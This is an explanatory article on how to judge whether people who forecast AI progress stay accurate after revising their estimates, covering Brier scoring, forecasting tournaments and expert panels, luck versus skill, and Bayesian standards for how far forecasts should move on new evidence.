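# Do people who forecast AI progress stay accurate when they revise their estimates?

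## What it means to stay accurate after a revision

Forecasts of AI progress are estimates of what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, or of how their use will affect work, science and public safety. Computer scientists, economists and experienced amateurs make these forecasts, and policymakers consult them. Forecasters soon revise most of their dates and probabilities as laboratories and outside testers publish new results. Someone who was accurate before a revision may not be accurate after it, so anyone who relies on a group of forecasters has to decide whose revisions to follow.

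Most careful studies of whether forecasters stay accurate after a revision use forecasts about world politics, where questions usually close within weeks or months and researchers can soon check the answers. The record on AI is shorter, and many of the questions don't close until 2030 or 2040.

### Forecasts, tournaments, panels and benchmarks

A probability forecast puts a number between 0% and 100% on an event that will either happen or not happen by a stated date. One example is "There is a 30% chance that Chinese and Japanese ships exchange fire in the East China Sea before the end of the year." Forecasts made only in words are too vague to check, and a number with a deadline leaves much less room for excuses. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, and that a forecaster who seems to have been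 wrong can always claim that the event almost happened or will happen eventually.

A person's first forecast is the number she gives when she first answers a question. If she later gives a different number, that is a revision, and the revision size is the absolute difference between the two numbers in percentage points. If she enters the same number again, that is a confirmation.

In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions by the same deadlines, and the organisers score everyone by one rule. The best-known example began in 2011, when IARPA, an agency that funds research for the US intelligence community, had five research programs compete to produce accurate probabilities. Over the first two years, it asked them more than 200 questions on subjects such as the price of Brent crude oil and leadership turnover in Russia and Zimbabwe. One of the five was the Good Judgment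 Project (2011–2015), whose forecasters worked alone, in teams or in prediction markets. Tetlock and colleagues explain that each year the project put its most accurate 2% of forecasters in elite teams of "superforecasters".

That label is now used well beyond the project. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) apply it to people who reached the top 2% in some year of the IARPA tournament, or who did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public site for the same kind of question. Both groups earned the label mostly by forecasting geopolitics, so when a superforecaster gives a date for an AI milestone, the label is evidence of how well she forecast a different subject.

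In 2017 IARPA launched a follow-up, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, in which three research groups looked for good ways to combine human judgment with machine models. The organisers assigned volunteers to the groups at random, so no group could win by recruiting better people. The first season ran from March to November 2018 and had 188 geopolitical questions. Volunteers could revise their forecasts as often as they liked while a question was open.

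The organisers of an expert panel instead choose people who know the subject, whether or not they have a forecasting record, and often return to the same people repeatedly. The main example for AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP (from 2025), which the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, surveys every month. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public, according to the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The institute has asked panellists what share of US work hours AI will assist and how much electricity it will use. In a later wave, described in its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked about catastrophes, cybercrime and when a major government will restrict the release of a model.

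If two surveys question different people, the average answer can change simply because different people replied. Surveying the same people each time lets researchers follow each person's revisions, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests may help them tell real updating from noise and find out which experts update well. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has only begun to supply such data. In spring 2026 the institute repeated a question from the first wave for the first time. The question was how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, so nobody can score the answers before then. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters took part in both waves, nine months apart.

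The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament falls between a tournament and a panel. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 of them experts, according to a post Bridget Williams wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. They answered 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some closing within a few years and others reaching far into the future. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade one another to change their forecasts, and whether accuracy on short-run questions was linked to beliefs about the long run.

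Much of the news that leads forecasters to revise their estimates about AI comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which developers and outside testers score AI systems. FrontierMath, for instance, consists of math problems that might take a doctoral student several days, and a system's score is the percentage it solves. A score like this is easy to turn into a forecasting question, and LEAP asked its panelists what score AI systems would reach by 2030. Benchmark scores can mislead about what a system does outside the test, but they are public, precise and frequent.

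### Scoring a forecast

Tournament researchers mostly use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised for weather forecasts in 1950. For each possible answer, take the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 for what happened, 0 for what did not), square it, and add up the squares. On a yes-or-no question, let f be the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. She missed by 1 − f on the answer that came true, and by the same amount on the answer that did not, so

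Brier score = (1 − f)² + (1 − f)² = 2(1 − f)².

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2, and a 50% forecast scores 0.5 whatever happens. Because the gaps are squared, big misses raise the score far more than small ones. If an event fails to occur, a forecaster who gave it 60% scores 0.72 and one who gave it 90% scores 1.62. Some authors, including Tetlock and colleagues in their short description of the measure, count the gap for only one answer, which halves every score.

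A forecaster who wants a low score does best by stating what she believes. Suppose she believes 70% but considers writing 90% to look decisive. She would then expect a score of 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 1.62 = 0.50, compared with 0.42 if she wrote 70%. In general, someone who believes p and writes r expects a score of 2[p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²], which is smallest at r = p, where it equals 2p(1 − p). So if she cares only about her score, she gains nothing by revising her forecast by more or less than her beliefs have changed.

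The Brier score combines two qualities, calibration and discrimination, and a forecaster can have one without the other. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that will happen than to those that won't. If three of ten questions resolve "yes", a forecaster who gives 30% every time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, and her average Brier score is 0.42. Another forecaster who gives 60% to the three events that happen and 40% to the seven that don't has perfect discrimination, but her calibration is poor because everything she gave 60% happened and nothing she gave 40% did. Her average score is 0.32.

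A revision can change one of these qualities without changing the other. If a startling benchmark result leads someone to raise all her AI forecasts by ten percentage points, she may become better calibrated. But her forecasts stay in the same order, so she is no better at predicting which milestones will come first.

Some forecasts given as percentages are not probabilities, so the Brier formula can't score them. For a quantity such as a FrontierMath score, Murphy and colleagues ask for percentiles. A panelist's 25th-percentile forecast is the value she thinks the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and her 50th is her median. These forecasts need a different scoring rule, and the natural measure of a revision is how far the median moved. LEAP has also asked panelists what percentage of the panel in 2030 will choose each of three descriptions of AI progress. A reader of *Introducing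 LEAP* objected that an answer of 30% is a predicted vote share and doesn't show how likely the panelist thinks the scenario is. The institute, which had initially reported the answers as probabilities, reworded its report.

### Three questions about one revision

Two forecasters, A and B, answer the same question. Some news arrives, and both revise upward.

| | First forecast | Score | Revision | Score |
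|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, if the event happens | 70% | 0.18 | 75% | 0.125 |
| B, if the event happens | 50% | 0.50 | 85% | 0.045 |
| A, if it does not happen | 70% | 0.98 | 75% | 1.125 |
| B, if it does not happen | 50% | 0.50 | 85% | 1.445 |

Say the event happens. Did A stay accurate after revising? That depends on which of three things one means.

A's forecast improved from 0.18 to 0.125 when she revised it, and B's improved from 0.50 to 0.045. These figures compare each person only with their own earlier forecast. If the news pointed toward the actual outcome, almost everyone who revised in that direction will have improved, including people who did so for poor reasons.

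A lost her rank when the two forecasters revised. She was well ahead of B on the first forecasts but is behind on the revisions, because B moved 35 points and she moved 5. Her revision did not make her own forecast worse. Researchers who study rank persistence examine whether the most accurate people in one period or set of questions are also the most accurate in the next. Forecasters can also keep their rank while becoming less accurate. If a misleading result leads everyone on a panel to revise in the wrong direction by similar amounts, all their scores get worse, but the best forecaster may still be the best.

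One can also ask whether the group would do better by giving A's forecasts more weight. Groups usually act on an aggregate, a single forecast computed from many people's forecasts, and the simplest kind is the average. The average of the two first forecasts is 60%, which scores 0.32. Counting A three times as heavily as B because of her earlier record would have given 65% and improved the score to 0.245. After the revisions, the simple average is 80%, which scores 0.08, but giving A the same extra weight lowers the forecast to 77.5% and worsens the score to 0.101.

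Even if one forecaster stayed more accurate than another, that would not settle how much weight to give each of them. Suppose C gives two events 90% and 50%, D gives them 60% and 75%, and both events happen. D is more accurate, with an average score of 0.22 to C's 0.26. But the average of their forecasts, 75% and 62.5%, scores 0.20, because each forecaster was more accurate on a different event. A group would therefore have done better by averaging the two than by relying only on D.

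None of this shows that B is the better forecaster. If the event had not happened, B would have led at the start, with 0.50 against A's 0.98, but her bold revision would have left her well behind. One question is very little evidence of either person's skill, and even over many questions an early lead is partly luck. Testing whether people stay accurate requires many forecasters and many questions, with each person's forecasts recorded before and after the news.

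### Why late forecasts score better

Comparing first forecasts with revisions can also mislead because revisions come later, and forecasting normally gets easier as a question nears its resolution date. More information is available, some answers have been ruled out, and less time remains for anything to change.

A forecaster's score can improve simply because time passes. Suppose a question closes in ten weeks and asks about an event with a 5% chance of occurring in any given week. The right forecast at the start is 40%, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.48 by the formula above. If eight weeks pass without the event, the right forecast falls to just under 10% and the expected score to 0.18. With one week left, they are 5% and about 0.10. A forecaster who adjusted only for the time remaining would therefore improve her expected score considerably without learning anything that others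 didn't also know.

Questions about AI can become easier suddenly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes each system's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When LEAP's eighth survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the institute asked panelists how long the longest would be by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Barring a correction by METR, a panelist who answered on May 9 could rule out any lower value. A panelist who answered on April 21 could not, so a difference in their accuracy would partly reflect when they answered.

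Forecasters also choose when to revise. Someone who waits until the news has nearly settled a question and then moves to 97% will score very well on late forecasts without having foreseen the outcome. A fair test therefore compares the revision with other people's forecasts on the same question on the same day, or adjusts statistically for the time remaining. The official measure in IARPA's 2011 tournament partly addressed this problem. Tetlock and colleagues write that it accumulated Brier scores across time as well as across questions. Under such a rule, a research program that reached the right answer two months before the deadline gained an advantage over one that reached it in the final week, even if their last forecasts were identical.

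## How much of an early lead is skill

Even when all forecasters answer the same questions on the same days, an early lead is partly luck, so only part of it is likely to last.

### Luck in a short tournament

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, measures luck by imagining a contestant who knows the true probability of every event. If every event has a true probability of 50%, she says 50% each time and always scores 0.5. A rival who says 60% each time scores 0.32 when an event happens and 0.72 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.52. His ten-point error worsens his average score by only 0.02, while luck moves his score on each question by 0.2 in either direction.

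Luck averages out slowly as questions accumulate. Its typical effect on the rival's average score after N questions is 0.2/√N. After 100 questions that is still 0.02, as large as the penalty for his error. MacKay calculates that the rival will beat the perfect forecaster 16% of the time over 100 questions and 2% of the time over 400. (MacKay halves all the scores, which doesn't change the odds.) The same formula gives him a 31% chance over 25 questions. To win over 100 questions, the rival needs more than 55 of the events to happen. Luck matters less when events are close to certain. If the true probability is 90% and the rival says 80%, his chance of winning over 100 questions is about 5%.

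In a real tournament nobody knows the true probabilities, so the organisers can only compare contestants with one another. MacKay estimates that if two people's forecasts typically differ by ten percentage points, a gap of less than 0.04 between their average Brier scores over 100 questions could easily be luck. He applied similar reasoning to a tournament that his mathematics department ran on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup. MacKay won, and his head of department came second by submitting bookmakers' odds. MacKay's lead was only a tenth of the margin that would have convinced him that the winner was the best forecaster.

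When a tournament has hundreds of contestants, a less accurate forecaster is more likely to finish first by luck. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated 300 contestants estimating the probabilities of 100 events, with true probabilities between 5% and 95%. The contestants' typical errors were spread evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. In the simulations, the winner most often ranked around 100th in true accuracy, and the most accurate contestants never won.

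A less accurate contestant can win because the best contestants give nearly the same forecasts and so get nearly the same score. Less accurate contestants do worse on average, but their forecasts are scattered, and a few happen to err toward the actual outcome on most questions. If all the true probabilities were 50%, Aldous would expect the winner's average Brier score to be around 0.46, which is better than the 0.5 that someone who knew those probabilities would get. Comparisons between two people are more reliable. In his model, a contestant whose errors are five points smaller than another's wins about 75% of the time over 100 questions, and one whose errors are ten points smaller wins about 90% of the time.

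The paradox depends on some contestants being nearly perfect forecasters. When Aldous assumed that even the best contestants were off by 15 points, the more accurate ones won more often, though less often than one might expect. He also assumed that contestants err independently, which he considers a serious weakness because real forecasters read the same news and tend to err in the same direction. He still thinks the practice of promoting each year's top performers deserves scrutiny.

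Both calculations also treat the questions as independent, but many questions about AI depend on how fast the whole field advances. A forecaster who expects fast progress everywhere will get many of them right in a fast year, so her results on 100 such questions may be much weaker evidence of skill than results on 100 unrelated ones.

### Do the leaders keep leading?

Being lucky one year doesn't make a forecaster more likely to be lucky the next, so researchers can test for skill by following the same people over time. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters stayed highly accurate for two years in a row, over hundreds of questions on many topics.

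People often cite two figures with this claim, a correlation of 0.65 between a forecaster's accuracy in one year and the next, and a retention rate of 70% among superforecasters. (A correlation of 0 would mean that one year's results didn't help predict the next year's, and 1 that they predicted them perfectly.) *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) cites the same page of *Superforecasting*, a popular book by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, for both figures.

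The 70% retention rate and the 0.65 correlation are hard to reconcile if retention means finishing in the top 2% again, as Kokotajlo takes it to. If scores in both years follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.65, only about 27% of one year's top 2% will be in the top 2% the next year. A 70% repeat rate would require a correlation of about 0.95. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) also explains that superforecasters didn't have to requalify; they kept their status unless they dropped out or asked to rejoin the ordinary forecasters. We can't treat the 70% as a measure of skill without knowing exactly what it counts.

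Atanasov and colleagues also provide a check on the 0.65 by comparing the rankings of people who forecast in two successive seasons without reaching the elite group. The correlation was 0.37 for 412 forecasters between the second and third seasons and 0.44 for 244 forecasters between the third and fourth. In prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, the correlations were only 0.25 and 0.18, perhaps because one large bet can greatly raise or lower a trader's ranking for the season.

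These correlations are probably too low for forecasters as a whole, because the analysis left out those who did well enough to be promoted. But the correlation of 0.65 may overstate individual skill if it includes people who spent the second year in elite teams.

The Hybrid Forecasting Competition provides evidence from a different pool of people. Before the 2018 season, a research group called SAGE gave 1,939 volunteers about 50 minutes of tests on reasoning, numeracy, thinking style and political knowledge. Only 559 went on to forecast, and the researchers analysed the 326 who made at least five forecasts. They compared each person's accuracy on the first 94 questions to close with their accuracy on the last 94. They repeated the study in 2019 with 398 questions and 547 paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

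Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, reported a correlation between the two halves of 0.36 for the volunteers and 0.54 for the paid workers. The volunteers answered an average of 14 questions each, compared with 55 for the paid workers, so luck probably affected their scores more.

The SAGE researchers also found that after only 20 questions had closed, a volunteer's track record predicted her later accuracy better than tests of intelligence, thinking style and knowledge did. They recalculated each volunteer's record after every ten questions that closed and used it, along with her test results, to predict her accuracy on the last 108 questions.

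That record included how often people had forecast and how accurately. Until about 40 questions had closed, the number of forecasts a volunteer had made predicted her later accuracy better than her past accuracy did, partly because frequent forecasters were revising their answers. The paid workers had to make at least five forecasts in each weekly session, so they differed less in how often they forecast. Among them, past accuracy was the better predictor from the first 20 questions on.

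Most of the forecasters knew little about the subjects in advance. The researchers suspect that past accuracy would be an even better guide in fields where people have real expertise, but they didn't test this. A panel forecasting AI progress would also have to wait a long time to collect 20 results if many of its questions close in 2030 or later.

### How far the leaders fall back

Suppose a forecaster's score each year is the sum of her skill and her luck, and her luck in one year is unrelated to her luck in the next. If luck matters equally in both years, the correlation between the two years' scores equals the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between forecasters. This correlation is also the best guess of the fraction of her first-year lead over the average that she will keep in the second year.

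At a correlation of 0.65, a forecaster who finishes two standard deviations above average, ahead of about 98% of the field, will on average finish 1.3 above next time, ahead of about 90%. This drop, called regression to the mean, can happen even if her forecasting hasn't become worse, because she was probably somewhat lucky the first time. Individual results vary widely, with about 95% of such forecasters finishing between 0.2 standard deviations below the mean and 2.8 above it.

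| Evidence | Correlation | Expected next result of someone 2.0 above average |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters, year to year (Kokotajlo, citing *Superforecasting*) | 0.65 | 1.3 |
| Ordinary forecasters, seasons 2 to 3 (Atanasov and colleagues) | 0.37 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary forecasters, seasons 3 to 4 (Atanasov and colleagues) | 0.44 | 0.9 |
| Volunteers, two halves of 2018 (Atanasov and Himmelstein) | 0.36 | 0.7 |
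| Paid workers, two halves of 2019 (Atanasov and Himmelstein) | 0.54 | 1.1 |

By these figures, between a third and two-thirds of an early lead lasts. Some of that may reflect free time rather than good judgment, because someone who has more time for forecasting every year will also tend to stay ahead. On the other hand, Kokotajlo speculates that the Good Judgment Project's figures understate how predictable accuracy is. Its forecasters were volunteers, and a new baby or a new job could make a good forecaster do badly that year. People who forecast for a living might be more consistent.

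### Talent and elite teams

The superforecasters don't seem to have fallen back as much as this arithmetic predicts. On a bell curve, the average member of the top 2% is about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so a correlation of 0.65 would bring the group's average down to about 1.6 the next year. But Mellers and colleagues report that the superforecasters defied regression to the mean two years in a row.

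But the superforecasters' working conditions had changed. In their elite teams, they could share information and question one another's reasoning. The project also paid for them to attend workshops. Kokotajlo, citing *Superforecasting*, reports that teams in the project were on average 23% more accurate than individuals. A superforecaster who was no longer lucky could therefore have stayed near the top with her teammates' help. Mellers and colleagues list this richer environment as one explanation for superforecasters' performance, along with ability, practised skills and motivation, and conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

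Atanasov and colleagues report a comparison that helps separate forecasters' talent from the effect of their surroundings. In the third season, when all the superforecasters worked in elite teams, returning members had average Brier scores about 0.025 lower (better) than newcomers who had qualified while forecasting alone. A year in an elite team may have improved the returning members, or only the most motivated may have come back.

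The other comparison gives more support to selection. In the fourth season, 122 superforecasters, 100 of whom had only just qualified, traded in their own prediction market instead of working in teams. The prices in their market had an average Brier score of 0.173, compared with 0.215 in a market of 404 ordinary forecasters. So the project had picked people who were still better as a group the next season, without the help of an elite team. But market prices don't show how far each trader fell back. The project could have measured this by leaving a random half of each year's top 2% where they were, but it invited all of them to join the elite group.

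### Giving fair credit for early and late forecasts

Who leads also depends on how the organisers score forecasts over time. The Good Judgment Project scored every forecaster for each day a question was open, using their latest forecast until they changed it. Suppose a question stays open for ten days and the event happens. Two people start at 50% and end at 90%, but one moves on day 3 and the other on day 9. Their last forecasts both score 0.02, but their daily scores average 0.116 and 0.404, where lower is better.

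If someone joined late, the project filled in the missing days with a typical score for her peers, so she neither gained nor lost by waiting. Researchers then often adjust for difficulty by comparing each person with others on the same question:

Standardised score = (her daily average − the group's average) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

A low score on a question that everyone found easy then earns her little.

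This method rewards diligence as well as early insight, because someone who makes an excellent first forecast and never updates it is still scored on it after news has made it out of date. Atanasov and Himmelstein found signs that diligence matters when they randomly split the questions of 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters into halves and compared each person's accuracy across the two. The correlation was 0.68 for first forecasts and 0.83 for last forecasts. (An earlier analysis of the project's data, using all forecasts, gave 0.75.) Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest that last forecasts also reflect how much effort a person puts into updating, which is a habit that persists across questions.

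To judge a forecast by when the person made it, researchers can use an item response model, a method that comes from educational testing. The SAGE group's version amounts to

Expected accuracy = d(t) + λθ.

Here d(t) is how accurate a typical forecaster is on that question with t days left, and it rises as the closing date approaches. The person's skill is θ, and λ measures how well the question separates skilled forecasters from unskilled ones. The researchers estimate all of these together from everyone's forecasts. A forecaster's skill estimate rises if she gives the right answer 70% two months before the question closes, when most people give it 50%, and falls if she gives it 90% on the last day, when most people give it 95%.

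Adjusting for time made past accuracy a better predictor of later accuracy. With 80 closed questions from 2018, the SAGE researchers' predictions accounted for 57% of the differences in later accuracy between people when they used item response estimates, 41% when they used a simpler statistical adjustment for time and difficulty, and 34% when they used scores that ignored timing. But on fresh questions, the simpler adjustment did about as well as the item response model, and it runs in seconds, while the model can take an hour.

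The scoring method can change which forecasters rank highest. In the Good Judgment Project's data, Atanasov and Himmelstein found a correlation of only 0.30 between item response estimates and standardised daily scores.

### Why one surprise is a different test

All these studies measure how well accuracy lasts across many questions or from one season to the next. None isolates how a forecaster's rank changes after one surprising piece of evidence, and a good long-run record could hide a bad response to such evidence. If a forecaster misreads a surprise and her score on one question worsens by a full point, her average over 100 questions worsens by only 0.01, half the penalty for the ten-point error in MacKay's example.

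Geopolitical tournaments cover topics as different as the price of gold and clashes at sea, so one piece of news seldom affects many questions at once. But a single benchmark result may affect most of the questions an AI panel is forecasting. A forecaster who overreacts to it could make the same mistake on all of them, with few unrelated questions to offset the errors.

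## How far a forecast should move on new evidence

To judge whether a forecaster overreacted to a surprise, we need to know how far she should have moved her estimate. We can calculate this with Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, once she has stated how likely the evidence was.

### Bayes' rule and a 30% forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to the claim that AI systems will reach some milestone by 2030. Next month a laboratory will publish its new system's score on a benchmark. She thinks the score has a 60% chance of being high if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false.

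In 1,000 situations like hers, the claim would be true in 300, and 180 of those would bring a high score. It would be false in the other 700, and 140 of those would also bring a high score. A high score should therefore move her forecast to 56%, because the claim is true in 180 of the 320 high-score cases. A low score should move it to 18%, because the claim is true in 120 of the 680 low-score cases.

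The same calculation is shorter in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

Odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a high score has a 60% chance when the claim is true and a 20% chance when it is false, its ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3. A 30% forecast means odds of 3 to 7, and multiplying them by 3 gives 9 to 7, or 56%. A low score has a ratio of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, which changes the original odds to 3 to 14, or 18%.

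A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, but it should still lower her forecast. If she moved from 30% to 56% after a high score and stayed at 30% after a low one, her forecast would average 38% after publication, although nothing had justified the increase.

How far a result should move a forecaster's odds on a claim depends only on the ratio between the result's probability if the claim is true and its probability if the claim is false. A result with a 6% chance if the claim is true and a 2% chance if it is false should move the odds as far as one with chances of 60% and 20%, since the ratio is three in both cases. Even a very surprising result should not change the forecast if it was equally unlikely either way.

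How many percentage points she should move depends on where she starts:

| First forecast | After a high score | After a low score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 3% |
| 30% | 56% | 18% |
| 50% | 75% | 33% |
| 80% | 92% | 67% |
| 95% | 98% | 90% |

All five of these forecasters interpret the score in the same way, yet a high score moves one of them by 26 points and another by only 3, so the size of a revision is a poor guide to who overreacted. The likelihood ratio implied by a person's two forecasts is a better guide. Someone who goes from 30% to 40% has treated the result as 1.6 times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false, and someone who goes from 30% to 70% has treated it as 5.4 times more probable. Forecasters can then debate that ratio, which should be closer to 1 if they doubt that the benchmark measures the right thing.

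The forecaster can multiply likelihood ratios when the pieces of evidence are independent of each other both if the claim is true and if it is false. Two independent high scores would take her from 30% to 79%. But if a second laboratory gets a high score only because it copied the first one's method, she has learned little from the second score and should stay near 56%.

### Why her next revision should average zero

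Before the score comes out, the forecaster can work out the two forecasts she might move to and how likely each is. She has a 32% chance of moving to 56.25% and a 68% chance of moving to 17.65%. Weighted by those chances, the two forecasts contribute 18 and 12 percentage points, which add up to her current forecast of 30%.

This always happens. The 18 points are the chance that the claim is true and the score is high, and the 12 points are the chance that it is true and the score is low. These are the only ways the claim can be true, so the two chances must add up to her present forecast. With more than two possible scores, the sum would just have more terms. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

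A rational forecaster can't expect new evidence to raise or lower her estimate on average. If she expects her estimate to average 40% after next month's results, she already has reason to make it 40% today.

She may still know whether an upward or a downward revision is more likely. In the example, a downward revision is more than twice as likely as an upward one, but the upward one would be more than twice as large. Similarly, the ten-week forecast described earlier should fall slightly after every uneventful week, but it would jump to 100% if the event occurred. A long run of small downward revisions on one question can therefore be rational.

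Across many unrelated questions, a rational person's upward and downward revisions should roughly cancel out. If a forecaster's probabilities rise by an average of five points a month, anyone could improve her forecasts by adding the five points early, and she is probably underreacting to news. This reasoning applies only to one person's forecasts, because a group's average can drift even when every member is rational.

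The rule also covers only probabilities and averages. Panels on AI often collect medians instead, and a rational person can expect her median to move in a particular direction. Suppose she thinks next year's top benchmark score will be either 50%, with probability 0.6, or 90%, with probability 0.4. Her median is 50%. If tomorrow's news will settle the matter, she has a 40% chance of raising her median to 90% and no chance of lowering it. Her expected score is 66%, and on average the news won't change it. So if a panel's median dates keep moving in one direction, that alone doesn't prove its members were slow to react.

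### Comparing movement with uncertainty

A forecaster who overreacts to both good and bad news can make revisions that average zero. To detect this overreaction, *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) compares how much a forecaster changes her mind with how much more certain she becomes.

A forecast's movement is the sum of its squared revisions. Its uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability. Uncertainty is largest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

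In the running example, the expected movement is

0.32 × (0.5625 − 0.30)² + 0.68 × (0.1765 − 0.30)² = 0.032.

Uncertainty starts at 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.210. It rises to 0.246 if the score is high and falls to 0.145 if the score is low. Its expected value is 0.178, so the expected fall is also 0.032.

The equality follows from the fact that revisions average zero. If a forecaster moves from p to r, a little algebra shows that

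(r − p)² − [p(1 − p) − r(1 − r)] = (2p − 1)(p − r).

The left side is movement minus the fall in uncertainty. The right side averages zero because p is already fixed when the news arrives and r equals p on average.

Expected movement is directly linked to accuracy because an honest forecaster's expected Brier score, 2p(1 − p), is twice her uncertainty. The forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.42 now and 0.355 after the score in the example comes out, an improvement of twice the expected movement. News that will probably leave her forecast almost unchanged can't be expected to make it much more accurate.

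If a question has a definite answer, uncertainty ends at zero, so the expected total movement of the forecast equals the uncertainty at the start. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two coin tosses and forecasts whether both will be heads. She starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, she drops to 0%, for a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, she goes to 50% and then to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The first toss is equally likely to land either way, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the starting uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

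A forecaster moves too much when she keeps changing her mind without becoming correspondingly more certain. This can come from overreacting to news or from base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to what one believed before. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019) point out in *Base-Rate Neglect* that base-rate neglect can even make someone less confident after seeing supporting evidence. For example, a forecaster at 90% who sees supporting evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 should move to about 95%, but if she judged by the new evidence alone, she would fall to 67%.

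A forecast has moved too little if the forecaster became very sure without changing it much along the way. Augenblick and Rabin show that underreacting to news and giving too much weight to earlier beliefs both have this effect.

Their test cannot detect predictable revisions from 50%, because the right side of the equation is then zero whatever the forecaster does next. Someone who moved from 50% to 75% every time would pass, although her revisions would be entirely predictable. Passing also doesn't show skill, since a person who says 30% about every event and never revises will pass if 30% of the events happen.

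### Why one question can't settle it

Augenblick and Rabin describe an imaginary forecaster whose probability that the Republicans will win the next presidential election goes from 35% to 54%, then to 78%, then back to 44%. Her movement is 0.21, while her uncertainty has risen slightly, from 0.23 to 0.25. This suggests overreaction but doesn't prove it, because a rational person's movement equals the fall in her uncertainty only on average. A rational person who happened to receive two strong pieces of evidence for one side and then one for the other would have made the same revisions.

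We would need to see far more movement to conclude from a single question that someone is irrational. For a rational forecaster who starts at 50%, the expected total movement is 0.25, and Augenblick and Rabin prove that the chance of exceeding 2.69 is less than 5%. Reaching 2.69 would take about 17 swings between 30% and 70%. Their simulations suggest that the true 5% cutoff is closer to 1.31, which would still take eight or nine such swings.

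However little a forecast moves on one question, that alone can't show that the forecaster underreacted. If a forecaster goes from 50% to 100% in fifty steps of one point, her total movement, measured as the sum of squared changes, is only 0.005, a fiftieth of what we would expect. But each step might have carried a small risk of news that would have sent her forecast to zero. If those risks were the right size, half of all rational forecasters in her position would follow exactly this path.

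The test is much more useful across many questions, because the ordinary statistics of averages then apply. Augenblick and Rabin advise using it only when total movement is at least 3. If every question starts at 30% and runs until the answer is known, a forecaster will typically need about 15 questions to reach that total. If she instead makes only one revision per question, like the one in the running example, she will need more than 90 questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to a geopolitical tournament with over 3,000 forecasters and nearly 300 questions, and found about 20% too much movement on average.

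A panel forecasting AI progress would struggle to supply many independent revisions, because revisions that all respond to one benchmark result count for little more than a single revision. Augenblick and Rabin also prove that if a forecaster reports only her expected value for a quantity, such as next year's top score, any sequence of revisions could be rational, however erratic, because she may consider a wide enough range of outcomes possible. To judge her revisions, we would also have to know how her spread of possible outcomes changed.

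### Too little movement in the laboratory

Psychologists can avoid these problems by running experiments in which they know the right answer. They tell people how the evidence is generated, show it to them, and compare their answers with the one Bayes' rule gives.

The early experiments found that people revise their estimates too little in response to new evidence, a tendency psychologists call conservatism. Edwards (1968), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, wrote that people change their opinions in an orderly way, usually in proportion to what Bayes' rule requires, but not by enough.

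In one such experiment, summarised on a site hosted by EPFL, a Swiss university, one bag contains 700 red and 300 blue poker chips, and another contains 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag and draws 12 chips, returning each one before drawing the next. Suppose 8 are red and 4 are blue. Each red chip has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 in favour of the mostly red bag, and each blue chip cancels one red. The four remaining red chips give odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, so the probability that the experimenter picked the mostly red bag is 97%. According to Knowledge (XXG), an online encyclopedia, most people answered about 70%, which would be the right answer after a single red chip.

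The size of the shortfall depends on the evidence. *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) reports three experiments. People were less conservative when each chip carried less information, but neither the number of chips nor the initial probabilities affected how conservative they were.

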